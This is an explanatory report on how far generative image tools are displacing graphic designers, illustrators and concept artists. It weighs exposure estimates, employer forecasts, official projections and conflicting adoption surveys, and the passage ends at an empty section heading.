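# Is generative AI displacing designers, illustrators and concept artists?

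## What do these artists do, and what would count as displacement?

Graphic designers, illustrators and concept artists are commercial artists, who make pictures and layouts for clients or employers. Image generators, which produce or edit pictures from written or visual instructions, became widely available in 2022, and many people expected them to replace commercial artists within a few years. Judging how far that has happened requires deciding what to count. An agency designer who loses her job, an illustrator whose regular magazine stops commissioning work and a concept artist who gets three weeks' work instead of his usual six have all lost income. Only the designer is likely to appear in unemployment figures, and any of these losses could have a cause other than AI.

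### The work and who pays for it

Graphic designers arrange type, images and colour for things like packaging, logos, websites, posters and magazines. A job usually begins with a brief, the client's description of what the design must achieve. Prospects' *Graphic designer*, a UK careers profile, also lists quoting for jobs, presenting ideas to clients, proofreading, preparing layouts for print, and commissioning illustrators and photographers. When a designer generates a picture instead of commissioning one, an illustrator loses a sale even though the designer keeps her job.

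Designers typically start on a salary and need several years of experience and contacts before they can work for themselves. Their median pay in the US was $61,300 a year in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In Britain, Prospects gives salaries of £18,000 to £23,000 for juniors and £35,000 to £55,000 for senior designers, while experienced freelancers charge £200 to £400 a day. Most British vacancies are in specialist advertising design agencies, but publishers, packaging firms, broadcasters, games companies and local councils also have in-house teams. Pay varies by employer. Truity's *Graphic Designer*, an American careers page, gives 2021 medians of $58,610 in specialised design services, $44,540 in publishing and $39,090 in printing.

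Illustrators make drawings, paintings and diagrams for books, greetings cards, packaging, advertisements, websites and games. Many never have an employer, and the UK National Careers Service's *Illustrator* lists the average salary only as "variable". A high proportion of illustration graduates go straight into freelance work, according to Falmouth University's *How to build a career as an illustrator*. Freelancers live on commissions, which are single paid jobs that they find themselves or through an agent who keeps a percentage. Falmouth describes publishing, particularly children's books, as one of the strongest markets, and newspapers and magazines as often one of the quickest ways to get commissions.

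Clients usually buy a licence to use an illustration. The British Copyright Council's *Illustrations* explains that the illustrator generally keeps the copyright and lets the client reproduce the work for a defined use, period and territory, such as on a book cover for two years in the UK. The fee depends on those terms. In Design Week's *Tips on getting paid fairly as a freelance illustrator*, the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, advises its members to charge more for more prominent uses, larger territories and longer periods, and to consider the client's size. An illustration for a national billboard campaign could therefore earn far more than one for a small florist's postcard, even if both took the same time to draw.

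London Freelance Branch's *Illustrations and cartoons*, an undated British rate guide, suggests a minimum of £600 for a jacket illustration on a book sold only in the UK. Illustrations inside the book may be paid for differently. The Australian Society of Authors' *Book Illustrations* says that trade publishers typically pay an advance and then royalties (a share of sales), while educational publishers commonly pay a lump sum.

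A concept artist designs how the characters, places and objects in a game or film will look before anyone builds them. According to *Concept artist (Games)*, a profile from ScreenSkills, the UK skills body for the screen industries, games concept artists work from a producer's brief, and their sketches show 3D artists, programmers and publishers what the game will look like. Most jobs are in video games, with others in film, television, animation and advertising. Prospects' *Concept artist* gives British salaries of £17,000 to £20,000 at entry level and £55,000 to £75,000 for senior artists. Freelance contracts typically last between two weeks and three months and pay an average of around £14 an hour. That is £112 for an eight-hour day, well below what an experienced freelance designer charges.

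The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a separate line for graphic designers in its overview of art and design occupations, but none for illustrators or concept artists. Assessing how those two groups are faring therefore depends much more on surveys, platform data and industry reports.

### What image generators do

An image generator learns from a very large collection of pictures paired with text. Most generators that appeared in 2022 use a method called diffusion. During training, the software adds random noise to pictures, and the model learns to remove it a little at a time. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided at each step by the user's words. The user needs no drawing skill, waits seconds or minutes, and can ask for another version at very little cost.

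Generative AI image tools at first mainly made single pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) announced public access to the company's generator that September, when it could already extend a picture beyond its original borders. Adobe (2023) then added Generative Fill to a test version of its professional editor, Photoshop, so that users could select part of an image and type what to add or replace. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) announced accurate lettering, which posters and packaging need, and a way to revise an image through conversation while keeping a character's appearance the same. In 2026 the products expanded into layout and whole design tasks. Tarre's *Anthropic expands Claude Design with new connectors* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Design can import a company's design system, its standard set of visual components, and check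 new work against it. EconoTimes' *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering* (2026) reported that Canva's Craft model decides where text and other elements go before it renders the image. In November Adobe (2026) introduced a test version of Firefly Design, which it says can take a brand identity, package or campaign from first idea to client review in one file. These are mostly the makers' own descriptions, which don't show how well the tools perform on a real brief.

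### Five ways to lose paid work

Displacement means a fall in artists' jobs, paid hours or fees that would not have happened without AI. It can take at least five forms, which show up in different kinds of data. The examples below are invented.

| Form | Example | Where it could show up |
|---|---|---|
| A job cut | An agency lays off two of its six designers | Payroll and employment statistics |
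| A post never filled | A junior designer leaves and the agency does not advertise the vacancy | Job advertisements, and later employment statistics |
| A commission never offered | A magazine editor generates a picture instead of calling an illustrator | Platform records, if the work used to go through a platform; otherwise surveys |
| A lower fee | A publisher offers £400 for a jacket that used to bring £600 | Earnings records and surveys |
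| Fewer hours | A studio hires a concept artist for three weeks instead of six | Data on hours or contract length, and surveys |

Job cuts and unfilled posts mostly affect employees, so they matter most for graphic designers and for concept artists on studio staff. Illustrators are more likely to lose commissions or accept lower fees. Lost commissions are the hardest of these changes to observe, because the illustrator never hears about them and cannot tell whether a former client has switched to an AI image generator, hired someone cheaper or stopped using illustrations.

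Fees can also fall while the number of people working stays level or even rises. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, explains the economics. If a tool takes over the less skilled parts of a job and leaves the specialist parts, specialists become more valuable and their pay can rise. If it gives many more people the specialist skill, more of them compete for the same work and pay falls. Either could happen in illustration. A count of working illustrators would not show the loss in the second case, because someone whose earnings fell from £30,000 to £20,000 would still be counted as an illustrator.

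AI can also add paid work. The same review points out that cheaper production can lead customers to buy much more, and that new technology can create new tasks. A small company that could never afford a designer might use AI to generate rough ideas, then pay someone to turn the best of them into a logo. One artist's loss of work therefore doesn't show that the profession as a whole has lost work, and an estimate for the whole profession has to include any paid work that AI adds.

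### Adoption and exposure

Adoption, the use of AI tools in paid creative work, is different from displacement. A designer who extends a background with Generative Fill and bills the client the same amount as before has adopted AI without losing income. If the tool cuts a three-day job to two days and she charges £300 a day, she loses £300 unless other paid work fills the third day. An illustrator who never uses an image generator can still lose a commission because the client used one.

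Usage figures have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, or more than half a billion a day, up from a little over 2 million a day in September 2022. These figures don't measure how many of those images replaced a paid commission, since many people make pictures for birthday cards and group chats that they would never have paid an artist to draw.

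Exposure, a more abstract measure, is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually begin with a task list, most often from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. O\*NET OnLine's *Graphic Designers* lists nineteen tasks, each with an importance score out of 100. Depending on the study, a panel of experts, a crowd of workers or, more recently, a language model then judges which tasks AI could handle. One method that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe is to ask ChatGPT whether it could match a human's quality on each task in half the time. The researchers then combine the answers, giving more weight to the more important tasks.

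Four of the designer's tasks illustrate how the exposure score is calculated. Their actual importance scores are 87 for generating new images on a computer, 86 for preparing files for print, 82 for conferring with clients about layout and 81 for researching a project's audience. Suppose a rater decides that AI can do the first two tasks but not the other two. The exposure score is then (87 + 86) ÷ (87 + 86 + 82 + 81), or about 51%.

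Exposure scores cannot support a forecast that half of designers will lose their jobs, for several reasons set out by Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. The scores leave out wages, prices, the cost of switching to the new technology and whether firms will adopt it. They are calculated as if the way of working will stay the same, although an important technology often changes it and makes some tasks unnecessary. They also depend on someone's opinion of what AI can do at a particular date, and opinions formed about the single-picture tools of 2022 quickly became outdated. Researchers also disagree about whether a high score means that the occupation might disappear or that its members might work differently.

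### What would have happened anyway

The definition of displacement includes a comparison with a world that nobody can observe, the one in which the same years passed without generative AI. Comparing work before and after 2022 is not enough, because several other things could have reduced it over the same period:

- Weak advertising and publishing budgets. Advertisers and publishers are major buyers of design and illustration, and when money is short they run fewer campaigns, commission fewer covers and press for lower fees.
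- The contraction in games and film after the pandemic. Studios that had expanded quickly cancelled projects and laid off staff, and concept artists need new projects more than most, since their work comes at the start.
- Offshoring. A client can send work to artists in countries with lower pay. A designer in London or Los Angeles loses the job all the same, but another human being gets it.

The causes can also combine. A publisher may try an image generator because its budget has shrunk, which makes it difficult to say how much of the lost commission is due to AI.

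The comparison can hide displacement as well as exaggerate it. For example, if commissions grew from 100 to 104 but would have grown to 110 without AI, then AI displaced 6 commissions even though artists have more work than before.

One common way to estimate the unobservable part is difference-in-differences. Researchers take a group that AI is likely to affect and a similar group that it is not, measure how each changed over the same period, and subtract one change from the other. In an invented example, the number of advertised design posts falls from 100 to 80 after image generators arrive. Over the same months, posts in a comparison occupation fall from 100 to 95. The estimated effect is

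(80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −20 + 5 = −15

or a fall of 15 points. The 5-point drop in the comparison occupation stands in for everything that was happening to the job market generally, and only the remainder goes down to AI.

This method assumes that both groups would have moved alike without AI, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Suppose an advertising slump hit design posts in particular and would have brought them down to 88 without AI. The real effect of AI was then 8 points, and the method overstates it by 7. The method can also understate the effect. If AI removed 3 posts from the comparison occupation, which would otherwise have ended at 98, then design posts would also have ended at 98 without AI, and the true effect was 18 points.

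Nobody can test the assumption directly, because it concerns something that did not happen. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before image generators arrived, and they can repeat the calculation with other comparison groups to see whether the result holds. They also have to choose a date that divides before from after, which is difficult because the technology arrived in stages. A study whose data end in 2023 can only measure the effect of tools much weaker than those on sale in 2026.

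## What was predicted, and which predictions have come due?

Economists, executives and consultants began putting numbers on AI's threat to creative jobs in 2023. Many of those numbers are exposure estimates or plans, though people have often quoted them all as forecasts. A claim that AI could do 26% of an occupation's tasks is an exposure estimate, which can be correct even if nobody loses a job. A studio executive who tells a survey that she expects to merge two job titles is describing a plan, which she can drop without having been wrong. People can check a dated forecast when the date arrives, but only if the outcome is one they can count.

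### Exposure and its retelling

On 26 March 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, in which Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that AI could automate 26% of the work in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, close to the 25% they estimated for all American jobs. Their estimates were higher for office and administrative support (46%) and legal work (44%).

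The economists started from 39 general work activities in the O\*NET database. They judged that AI could do 13 of them, up to level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point difficulty scale, then calculated how much of each occupation's essential work those 13 made up, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. The 13 include getting information, scheduling, keeping records and doing administrative work. None of them is drawing, designing or thinking up ideas, although Hatzius and colleagues name DALL-E among the tools they have in mind. For an illustrator, the estimate therefore covers work such as research, planning and paperwork much better than making the picture. It also depends heavily on how capable the economists assumed AI would become. Under different assumptions, the figure for the whole US economy ranged from 14% to 27%, and it reached 35% only when they assumed that AI could also work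 with robots to do physical tasks.

Hatzius and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that AI would replace workers in jobs with at least 50% exposure and assist workers in jobs with 10% to 49%. On that basis, AI would replace 7% of American workers and assist 63%. They expected AI mainly to make people more productive outside legal, administrative and manual work, and did not predict that a quarter of artists would lose their jobs. They expected the effects to take ten years, starting when about half of businesses had adopted generative AI, but did not say which year that would be.

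Some sources reported the 26% figure accurately, including the World Economic Forum's *How might generative AI change creative jobs?* (2023), which gave it as the share of "work tasks" that AI could automate. The most striking number in Hatzius and colleagues' paper was their estimate that AI could expose "the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs" to automation. Nine days later, a Twitter thread by Banks (2023) misreported this as a Goldman Sachs prediction that "300 million jobs will be lost to automation".

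The difference lies in the words "exposed" and "equivalent". If AI could do a quarter of each of four designers' work, the exposed work would add up to one full-time job, but all four may still have jobs. It would be the same mistake to read 26% of tasks as 26% of jobs, and one of Goldman's own charts makes that easy because its title describes the figures as shares of "industry employment exposed to automation".

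### What employers said they expected

CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024) estimated that AI would "disrupt" 203,800 payroll jobs in American entertainment by 2026, or 16.1% of the total. Film, television and animation accounted for 118,500 of them and games for 52,400. The consulting firm surveyed 300 executives and managers at American entertainment companies between 17 November and 22 December 2023. It asked whether they expected AI to lead their division to merge or replace job titles over the next three years, what percentage of jobs this would affect, and which roles. It then combined the answers with employment statistics, data on occupational tasks and job advertisements, but did not give the formula.

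The findings for individual professions rest on small numbers of people. Of the 150 managers surveyed in film, television, animation and broadcasting, roughly a quarter (about 38) named graphic designers as vulnerable, and 15% (about 23) named illustrators. The survey's figures for concept art are about tasks. In the same group, 26% thought AI would affect concept art and visual development, as did 40% of the 60 respondents in games and streaming. A manager could expect AI to affect concept art without expecting to employ fewer concept artists.

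"Disrupted" is also ambiguous. CVL Economics used it for jobs that companies would consolidate, replace or eliminate, and cautioned that its total "doesn't necessarily translate to 204,000 job losses". Elsewhere in the report, it described the jobs as "displaced" and "adversely affected". The trade news site C21Media, in *Generative AI revolution could impact 200,000-plus jobs in US, survey suggests*, used "lost or severely affected".

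The estimate leaves out freelancers, and therefore most illustrators, which would make it too low. It also leaves out new jobs, although 94% of respondents expected AI to lead to new roles or titles in their organisations. Some answers are hard to believe. Three quarters of respondents said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, yet only 25% of companies had an AI programme in place and another 47% were planning one or just starting. Some managers were probably counting very minor changes, or changes they expected soon.

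The Animation Guild, the Concept Art Association and two other creative organisations commissioned the research. According to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site, they meant to use it in their contract negotiations. The sponsors stood to benefit from a high estimate, but the respondents were managers, whose interests were different.

A year later, in a much larger survey for the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), employers said which roles they expected to grow or shrink in their own organisations by 2030. Graphic designers came just outside the ten fastest-declining jobs. Creative Boom's *It's official* gave their rank as 11th, and the sample as 1,000 employers with more than 14 million workers in 55 countries. Employers attributed the expected decline to AI and wider digital access. In the 2023 edition, employers had rated graphic design a moderately growing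 job.

A rank doesn't show how many designers would lose their jobs, and employers' plans for their own staff don't cover the work they commission from freelancers. The same survey also put UI and UX designers, who design how apps and websites look and work, among the ten fastest-growing jobs. Some employers may therefore expect to move design posts from one job title to another, which would hurt designers who can switch much less than those who specialise in print or packaging.

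### Official projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment projections for graphic designers have been positive but weakening. The 2022–32 projection had the number of designers rising 3%, from 270,900 to 279,800 (O\*NET OnLine, *Arkansas Employment Trends*). The 2024–34 projection has it rising 2%, from 265,900 to 271,500 (O\*NET OnLine, *Wisconsin Employment Trends*). The projected total for 2034 is only 600 higher than the 2022 figure. Adobe's *Economic state of creative professions* gives the average projected growth for all occupations over 2024–34 as 3.1%.

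The 2024–34 figures also include about 20,000 job openings for graphic designers a year, or about 200,000 over the decade. Only 5,600 of those would come from growth. The rest would come from designers retiring or changing occupation, and an employer that replaces some of its designers with AI may not fill those posts.

The newest round, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), came out on 27 August and covers 2025 to 2035. It projects 1.5% employment growth in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, compared with 3.5% for all jobs. This group includes graphic designers, special effects artists and animators, but also musicians, athletes and journalists, so prospects could differ considerably between occupations. As in the employers' survey, job titles matter. Nossi College of Art's *Is Graphic Design Still a Good Career in 2026?* points out that the Bureau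 counts web developers and digital designers separately, and projected 7% growth for them in the 2024–34 round.

AI is one of many influences on these figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considered image and video generation when choosing which occupations to research, but it describes the uncertainty about AI's effects as very high and issues new projections every year. It also treats exposure to AI separately from employment. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* sort occupations into four broad levels in a supplementary table. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that 206 occupations fell into the highest level and explained that the ranking does not identify which jobs will disappear.

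Nobody can properly check the projections yet, because the Bureau gives a projected figure only for the final year. Even a correct projection wouldn't rule out displacement, since the number of designers might have grown faster without AI.

### Predictions that artists had little to fear

The opposite prediction, that image generators would never be good enough for professional use, has no deadline, so it can be disproved but never confirmed. Taken literally, it was disproved by June 2023, when Marvel's *Secret Invasion* reached Disney+ with an opening sequence that AI had produced much of. OpenAI had opened DALL-E to everyone less than a year earlier. CVL Economics recounts that viewers objected, and that the visual effects company Method Studios replied that art directors, animators and artists had also worked on the sequence. The example therefore doesn't show that AI could have done the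 whole job without them.

In McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production*, industry leaders made a more cautious prediction about whole productions, saying there were limits to how deeply AI would disrupt the making of established kinds of film and television. They may be right, but they gave no date or measure, so their prediction is no easier to check than the Goldman Sachs estimate.

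The prediction that AI would only create work has a similar problem, since a single commission lost to an image generator would disprove it. A more reasonable question is whether AI will create at least as much paid work as it removes. The finding that 94% of entertainment managers expected new roles or titles doesn't help much here, because a company can create an "AI art lead" role and still lay off three illustrators. CVL Economics itself considered it too early to judge whether new jobs would make up for the losses.

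Hatzius and colleagues cited research by the economist David Autor and co-authors, who found that 60% of today's American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. They also cited work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggesting that since the 1980s technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles for them. The first finding is more encouraging, but it describes the workforce as a whole, which can stay employed even as illustrators leave their field for jobs such as nursing.

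The closest thing to a dated optimistic forecast for designers is the "moderately growing" rating from 2023, which looked ahead to 2027. Employers reversed it two years later, but their change of mind doesn't show that the rating was wrong. Neither it nor the gloomier rating that replaced it can be judged until employment figures are available for the years they cover.

### The forecasts that fell due in 2026

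Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, told the Bloomberg New Economy Forum in Singapore on 9 November 2023 that a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years. "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now," he said. His forecast came due on 9 November 2026.

The meaning of "10% of that" is less clear. The Peninsula's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023), which reprinted Bloomberg's own story, presented it as a claim about cost. Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%* presented it as a claim about labour and time. The headline of No Film School's *Former DreamWorks CEO Thinks AI Could Cut 90% of Animation Jobs* made it a claim about employment.

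Katzenberg's own words best fit a cut in total labour. Five hundred artists working for five years is 2,500 artist-years, and a tenth of that is 250. A studio could reach 250 with 50 artists working for five years or with 500 working for six months. If both the number of artists and the production time fell to a tenth, the film would need 25 artist-years, or 1% of the original, which is probably not what he intended.

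Katzenberg was describing one film, so none of these readings implies a loss of 90% of animation jobs. If studios used the savings to make ten times as many films, they would need as many artists as before. He seemed to expect some expansion. TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI* quotes him comparing AI to the printing press and the movie camera, which he said had "expanded creativity".

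To settle the forecast, a studio would need to show that it made an animated film of the highest standard with no more than 250 artist-years of work. Film credits can't establish this, because they list names but not how many months each person worked. The studio's staffing records could, and a budget would be a reasonable substitute. The long production times Katzenberg described are another difficulty, because a film that took five years and came out in November 2026 would have started in 2021, before image generators were widely available. The amount of work it took would be weak evidence of what a new film would need. A fast production would be a better test, since a film that took 500 artists six months could have started in May 2026 and still met the deadline.

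The deadline for Katzenberg's forecast passed without a publicly documented example of the reduction he predicted. The available evidence is against the forecast. Several of the executives McKinsey interviewed said that AI output was not yet good enough to cause meaningful disruption, and that in many cases it fell short of premium production standards. These are opinions about tools that are improving quickly, and are weaker evidence than staffing records would be. The forecast still counts as a miss for now, because Katzenberg predicted a large and visible change and nobody has shown that it happened. A studio could change that by publishing records of a film it had already finished, and the same reduction could still happen a few years later.

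The CVL Economics estimate of 203,800 disrupted jobs has also reached its deadline, but it cannot be checked as worded. US payroll statistics count jobs without recording whether AI changed them. Even if film, television and animation companies had cut exactly 118,500 jobs by the end of 2026, weak demand or cancelled projects could have caused most of the cuts. If employment had stayed level, the estimate could still have been right, because its definition of disruption includes companies replacing old roles with new ones.

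A better test would be to ask the same 300 managers how many jobs their divisions had actually merged, replaced or cut because of AI, and compare the answers with what they expected in 2023. The managers might still blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But the comparison would at least show which companies had carried out their plans, and a count of jobs lost would be much more useful than another total for jobs "disrupted".

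## How many designers and artists use AI, and for what?

Surveys published in 2026 differ widely on how many creative workers use AI. In *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, May (2026) reported on a survey by the design marketplace Envato in which 87% of respondents used AI at work at least occasionally and 58% used it every day. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) found that 85% of the artists they surveyed never used generative AI in their work. Each figure may be accurate for the people who answered, but neither reliably estimates use among all designers and illustrators.

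### Who ran the surveys, and who answered

Envato, owned by the stock-image company Shutterstock, sells design assets and AI tools. Its survey covered 1,033 people in creative jobs in 103 countries and territories. May's article about the survey is labeled "Sponsored". Shutterstock's president, Hichame Assi, told May that the idea for the survey came from watching how Envato's users worked. If most respondents were Envato customers, the survey reached many people who already buy design assets or AI tools and few who draw everything themselves.

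Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) is more useful here because it reports results by profession. Of those surveyed, 41% of graphic designers and 34% of illustrators and artists used AI daily. The survey covered nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the US, Britain and Japan. These percentages are probably a little high because Adobe excluded anyone who said they were not at all familiar with AI, which removed some non-users.

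Creative Boom's *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026) found that 86% of 882 creative professionals, weighted towards Britain and the US, used AI tools in their work. The magazine doesn't say how it recruited them. Only 10% thought AI's overall effect on the industry was positive, which suggests that many use tools they have doubts about. DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers 81 percent say AI dulls creativity* (2026) similarly found that two thirds of young British creatives use AI tools but only 52% trust them.

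The lowest figure from the large surveys comes from the SNAAP Pulse Survey, which the University of Texas at Austin ran in late 2025 among more than 2,000 American arts and design graduates. Foley (2026), in *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*, reported that 52% used AI professionally, that adoption was higher among those who could "afford to take the risk", and that illustrators were warier than others. The university has no image software to promote by reporting high use. However, some arts graduates have since moved into other work, and their use of AI may have nothing to do with design.

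| Survey | Who answered | Who ran it | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envato, reported by May | 1,033 creatives in 103 countries | A seller of design assets and AI tools | AI use at work | 87% at least occasionally, 58% daily |
| Adobe, June 2026 | Nearly 2,000 professionals and paid creators who knew something about AI | A seller of design software and AI tools | Daily AI use | 41% of graphic designers, 34% of illustrators and artists |
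| Creative Boom | 882 creative professionals | A design magazine | Use of AI tools in their work | 86% |
| SNAAP, reported by Foley | Over 2,000 US arts and design graduates | A university | Professional use | 52% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists, mostly recruited through artists' online networks | University researchers | Any use of generative AI in their work | 15% (85% never) |

Contra Labs' *Creative Intelligence Report* (2026) has by far the largest sample, by its own count more than 150,000 working creatives. Contra runs a marketplace for freelancers and combined the creatives' answers with data from it. A sample that large almost eliminates random error. A result of 58% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,033 randomly chosen people, and about a quarter of a point with 150,000. But a large sample doesn't correct for self-selection, which distorts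 results when people who answer differ from people who don't. If AI users are twice as likely as non-users to take part, a profession in which half the members use AI will appear to have 67% users, regardless of sample size.

Adobe, Envato and Contra sell to the people they survey, and reports of widespread AI adoption may make designers feel they should subscribe to something. Their figures can still be accurate, and Envato published the unflattering finding that only one in four respondents had seen any financial benefit from AI. But the sponsor chooses the questions, and their wording can greatly affect the results. Adobe's *2026 Creators’ Toolkit Report* (2026), a survey of more than 16,000 creators, found that 87% of those using creative AI said it had accelerated the growth of their "business or audience". Someone who had gained followers but earned nothing could truthfully agree, because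 the wording covers both.

### The artists who refuse

Jiang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran their survey between October 2025 and January 2026. They found 35 participants by handing out flyers at a convention and asking artists they trusted to pass the survey on. The other 343 responded to posts that artists in Jiang's network shared on Bluesky, Instagram, Discord and other platforms. They had to provide evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio, before they received a personal link to the survey. Anyone who had earned any income from visual art could take part, but three quarters said they made their living mainly from it. Participants included illustrators, graphic designers and concept artists, along with some tattoo artists and animators.

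Almost all of them (99%) disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly. Some had tried the early image generators but stopped because the results were unusable or because they learned that the companies had trained the software on artists' work without permission. Even so, about 45% came across AI-generated images in their practice every day, and one 3D artist described clients sending generated pictures as a starting point.

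Roughly a third of participants said their clients or superiors encouraged AI use, a third said they discouraged it, and 32% said they did neither. Some in the last group received mixed messages, such as an illustrator whose publishing clients firmly opposed AI while those in advertising were more relaxed. Most of the artists who were discouraged from using AI were freelancers or dealt directly with clients, who worried about copyright, quality and reputation. Those under pressure to use it tended to be employees whose managers expected it to save time. One participant's former boss had told staff that anyone who wanted a future at the company needed to embrace AI. Employees who disagree with their managers about AI have less freedom than freelancers, who can look for clients who share their views.

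AI had also reduced their income, according to 54% of participants, while 43% reported no effect. More said it had reduced their opportunities to earn (90%) and their job security or the stability of their clientele (75%). A third said clients or employers now expected faster work, though 65% had seen no change in deadlines. A few had benefited, including an illustrator who said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers for handmade work. The artists were judging for themselves whether AI was the cause of these changes, which is difficult when advertising and publishing budgets are also weak.

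Jiang and colleagues warn that their recruitment may have distorted the results. They presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace, which could have attracted people with strong or negative experiences and put off those with neutral or positive ones. About nine in ten participants who gave a location lived in the US, Canada or Europe. The researchers therefore don't claim to represent all professional visual artists. Their warning seems justified, since 42% of the illustrators and artists in Adobe's survey said they were excited about AI. Even allowing for Adobe's own biases, the two surveys are very unlikely to have both reached a typical cross-section of illustrators.

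### How "58% daily" and "85% never" can both be accurate

These two figures make the disagreement look slightly larger than it is, because someone who uses AI once a week belongs to neither group. It is fairer to compare the 87% of Envato's respondents who use AI at least occasionally with the 15% of Jiang and colleagues' respondents who ever use it, a gap of 72 percentage points.

Text tools are one possible explanation. Envato's survey covered research and administration as well as making images, so a designer who drafts emails with ChatGPT every day but never generates an image could count as a daily user. But text tools make very little difference in Jiang and colleagues' sample. There, 85% of participants never used generative AI of any kind and 88% never used image generators, so only about 3% used text tools alone.

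Some artists may also have hidden their use of AI. Respondents had identified themselves as professionals to get into the survey, and they came from networks where using AI can damage a reputation. But even if half the AI users in the sample had denied using it, the true share would be 30%, far below Envato's 87%.

Most of the gap therefore probably comes from who was asked, which can have a large effect on the results. Suppose, for example, that out of 1,000 artists, 400 use AI daily, 200 use it occasionally and 400 never use it.

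- A software company surveys its customers. It hears from 120 daily users, 60 occasional users and 27 non-users, and reports that 58% of respondents (120 of 207) use AI daily.
- Researchers recruit through networks of artists who mostly oppose AI. They hear from 24 users and 136 non-users, and report that 85% of respondents (136 of 160) never use it.

Everyone has answered honestly, but in fact 40% use AI daily and 40% never use it. With different response rates, a profession with very different AI use would produce the same two survey results, so averaging the surveys wouldn't give the right answer either.

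### What they use it for

Adobe's June survey asked how much AI contributed to six common tasks. The percentages below cover only the respondents who do each task.

| Task | Any AI use | Helps with some aspects | Does a substantial amount | Performs the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching references, styles and inspiration | 86% | 41% | 32% | 13% |
| Brainstorming | 83% | 45% | 28% | 10% |
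| Preparing final work (sizes, formats and so on) | 74% | 35% | 30% | 9% |
| Revising after feedback | 67% | 35% | 24% | 8% |
| Organising files | 65% | 28% | 26% | 11% |
| Reviewing work with colleagues or clients | 56% | 29% | 19% | 8% |

Designers most often use AI at the start of a job, when they are collecting references for a mood board (a set of pictures that conveys the intended style) or trying out ideas. Gallup also found that artists use generative AI mainly in the early stages of creative work. Bad suggestions do little harm at this stage because a designer can discard many of them to find one good idea, without showing the rejects to the client.

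AI is also common in retouching and other finishing work. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) drew on a survey of 1,433 American and British creatives, who were not told that Adobe was involved. Of the American photographers, 58% made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting backgrounds, 50% to combine several images and 45% to retouch colour and tone. Designers and illustrators do some of the same jobs when they prepare pictures for a layout, but their percentages could be quite different. According to the same research, AI is taking over much of the first round of variations, leaving people to choose between them, direct the work and deal with clients.

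The artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey were mostly hostile to AI, but some used it for administrative work. One used ChatGPT to find marketing keywords for Amazon, and another used AI to transcribe meetings. Only a handful chose to use image generators, for example to extend a picture in Photoshop.

It is much harder to establish how often the client receives something that AI made. The closest figure in Adobe's table is the 9% who said AI performs the task of preparing final work. But that task includes resizing and reformatting, so the 9% could include a designer who drew a poster by hand and used AI only to resize it. In Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), more than 400 creative professionals said they used AI on over 40% of their projects on average. A project would count whether AI drew the finished picture or only suggested a colour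 scheme that the designer rejected.

Some evidence suggests that generated images usually remain drafts. According to Agile Brand Guide's *87% of AI-Using Creators Say the Technology Is Accelerating Business Growth*, Adobe distinguishes between "faster-to-draft" and "ready-to-publish" when describing what AI does for creators. An art director told Adobe's researchers that her team could use AI for storyboards and mock-ups but could not generate people in final advertisements. These accounts are consistent with the table, but they don't give a percentage. To get one, a survey would have to ask about particular paid jobs, such as each respondent's last five, and whether the files the client received contained anything AI-generated.

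### Use that clients don't know about

More than half of the AI users in Envato's survey had used AI on important client work without telling the client. If "AI users" means the 87% who use it at least occasionally, that is more than 43% of all respondents. The figure could include both a designer who used AI to remove a lamp post from a photograph and an illustrator who sold a generated portrait as her own drawing.

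Adobe's survey of creators found more openness about AI use than Envato's. Agile Brand Guide reports that 49% always or often disclosed their use of AI, while 18% rarely or never did. The two surveys' figures are not directly comparable, because many of the creators Adobe surveyed publish their own work and have no client to tell.

Illustrators have strong reasons to keep quiet about using AI. A scientific illustrator and concept artist told Jiang and colleagues that being caught with AI art was a "death sentence" in any serious field, because art directors would immediately blacklist the artist. Other artists in the survey feared false accusations, and one now records the process of making most pieces as proof. A designer might also worry that a client would refuse to pay for three days of work after learning that she had finished in two.

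Companies can be secretive too. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, argues that media firms are "coy about their AI use" because they fear a public backlash and want to protect their copyrights. A survey of clients might therefore miss both AI use that designers hid from them and AI use that the clients preferred not to admit.

In surveys, some illustrators may understate their use of AI to protect their reputations, while employees whose bosses are pushing AI may overstate theirs. Others may not realize they are using it, because software companies have built generative features into ordinary tools such as Photoshop.

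### Slow adoption, or fast but partial?

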